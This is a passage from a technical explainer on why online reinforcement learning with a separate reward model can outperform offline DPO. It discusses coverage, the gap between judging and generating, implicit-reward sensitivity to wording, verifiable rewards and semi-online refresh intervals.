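- Reward models might be better at using varied data. When all the human pairs were replaced by pairs that the fine-tuned model wrote and GPT-4o labelled, a round of online training after offline DPO still helped.
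- Online training might do a better job of keeping the policy near the reference model. Both kinds of run used the same penalty, and HyPO's extra penalty did not close the gap with PPO.

The last of these tests is weaker than it looks. According to the coverage argument, DPO's penalty acts only on the responses in its training data. In the online runs, the policy generated those responses itself, so the same penalty formula constrained it more effectively.

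In the second test, when the pairs came from the fine-tuned model, online training from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. The original human pairs came from many different policies. Much of the 10-to-12-point gap may therefore come from training on the model's own responses, whether or not a reward model labels them.

The online runs also refreshed their data very little, because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training began. By the definitions used for the other experiments, the run from the fine-tuned model is therefore offline training on the model's own responses. It shows the value of labelling those responses with a reward model, but not the value of constantly replacing them.

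### Removing the gap between judging and writing

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. A round of online training after offline DPO improved the win rate by at most about one point.

In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A model can't score a summary this way without the human-written one, and if it had that, it could output it directly. Online training didn't improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy hadn't already reached the maximum.

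They also checked that ordinary summaries are easy to judge. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries, and much larger ones were no better.

These results fit the explanation, but some of them also fit other explanations. For example, there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. All the tests use one main task, one family of fairly small models and one kind of judge. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations, but did not test this.

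### Do policies judge badly because they also have to write?

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account by showing that a policy doesn't have to learn to write correct answers to judge them. Like Swamy and colleagues, however, they find that a separate reward model usually judges ordinary responses better than a policy's implicit reward does.

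The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, not on the probability itself. To score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ, a policy never needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148 when δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy could rank all answers correctly by this margin and still generate a correct one less than once in six million attempts.

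In an experiment on graphs, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. The correct answers were Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The model's implicit reward, which is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to answers, ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the same model did not generate a single correct cycle.

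One explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a response using the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to reflect meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the response's particular tokens, so training on one response may not raise the reward of another with the same meaning, and can lower it.

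In one experiment, models were trained to prefer agreement to disagreement with a statement, using only a few fixed responses. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these responses perfectly. When the responses were reworded, the separate reward model was still right 100% of the time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. With real preference data and models of up to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were also more accurate on paraphrases and translations. On new subjects, such as maths and code after training on chat, implicit rewards did equally well or better.

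This could explain why having a reward model label the policy's own responses helps. Many of those responses express familiar ideas in new words, and a separate reward model has the advantage in judging them. The explanation also fits both tasks on which online training failed to help. Two-word summaries leave little room for rewording, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so sensitivity to wording is not a weakness there. However, these experiments only tested how well the models judge responses, and did not train policies on the new labels.

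The Hamiltonian cycle result weakens the claim that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the policy must also learn to generate responses, but it does not refute the broader idea that reinforcement learning benefits from a simple reward. It is an extreme case of what Tang and colleagues observed, that training with a pairwise loss produces a model that ranks responses well but generates poor ones.

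### When the reward is a live check

The puzzle arises only if the reward model learned solely from the pairs that DPO also uses. The data-processing argument no longer applies if a program tests each new response, because running new code against its tests shows whether it works, which the stored data may not. A reward model trained on other data, or an AI judge, can also add information, though its judgements may be wrong. Tang and colleagues expect online training to have a clear advantage when it has access to the true reward, and were surprised to find one without it.

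A sound answer checker used during training also stays reliable as the policy changes. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, by contrast, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original pairs, which helps explain why the policy's quality eventually fell.

The information gained from checking an answer depends on how often the model's attempts succeed. If the model solves a problem half the time, each pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information. At a success rate of 2%, the average is about 0.14 bits, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the results about how to succeed. Exploration therefore matters more with verifiable rewards than with learned ones. The aim is to find correct answers that the model rarely writes, but a learned reward also requires the policy to stay within the range of outputs that the reward model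 scores accurately.

Offline training can also use a checker, but only on stored responses. When Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and semi-online DPO on maths, each refresh gave the semi-online runs newly checked answers. In their chat experiments, an existing reward model scored the new responses instead. The original puzzle doesn't arise in either case, because the runs with refreshed responses received more information.

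### What the explanations predict for semi-online training

The explanations differ in how often the policy should need new responses.

| Explanation | What new responses provide | Prediction for semi-online training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact freshness matters | Samples from the current policy | Any lag lowers the final reward |
| Coverage | Data near the policy's current behaviour | The safe interval depends on how far the policy moves |
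| Judging is simpler than writing | Responses for the reward model to rank | A few large batches can give most of the benefit |
| Reward models handle rewording better | Correct labels for new wording | Refreshes help when the policy's wording changes |
| Live checks add information | New facts about the task | The benefit depends on how informative the new checks are |

The evidence suggests that samples don't need to be exactly fresh. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the samples slightly did no harm, and for DPO on maths, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them every update.

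A limited lag is safe because a policy that has moved only a little still produces responses much like those in the last batch, so the batch still covers them. This fits the earlier finding that asynchronous GRPO needs a lower learning rate when refreshes are less frequent.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) develops this idea into a theory of training in batches. With a fixed dataset of $n$ pairs, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. An online learner can reduce the error faster because, after a first batch of about $C$ pairs, the updated policy is closer to the best one and generates a more informative next batch with better coverage. The gain comes from updating the policy between batches, so the method doesn't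 need fresh samples after every update or a special exploration technique. The theory assumes live feedback, for example from an AI judge, so it does not explain why a reward model trained only on the original pairs would help.

Swamy and colleagues' results are closest to the prediction that a few large batches are enough. One pass through their data takes about 725 updates, and a single new batch after offline DPO still improved the policy. But they did not try shorter intervals, so their experiments can't show how much refreshing the samples more often would have added.

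A researcher could combine the two kinds of experiment by training a reward model only on the stored pairs, then varying the refresh interval from one update to a whole run and comparing the policies at equal KL divergence. Also labelling the same responses with a live check, in a separate version, would show how much of the benefit comes from new information. If short intervals helped even without new information, coverage would be the better explanation. If one large batch did just as well, the advantage would come from the reward model's ability to judge responses the policy had not learned to rank.
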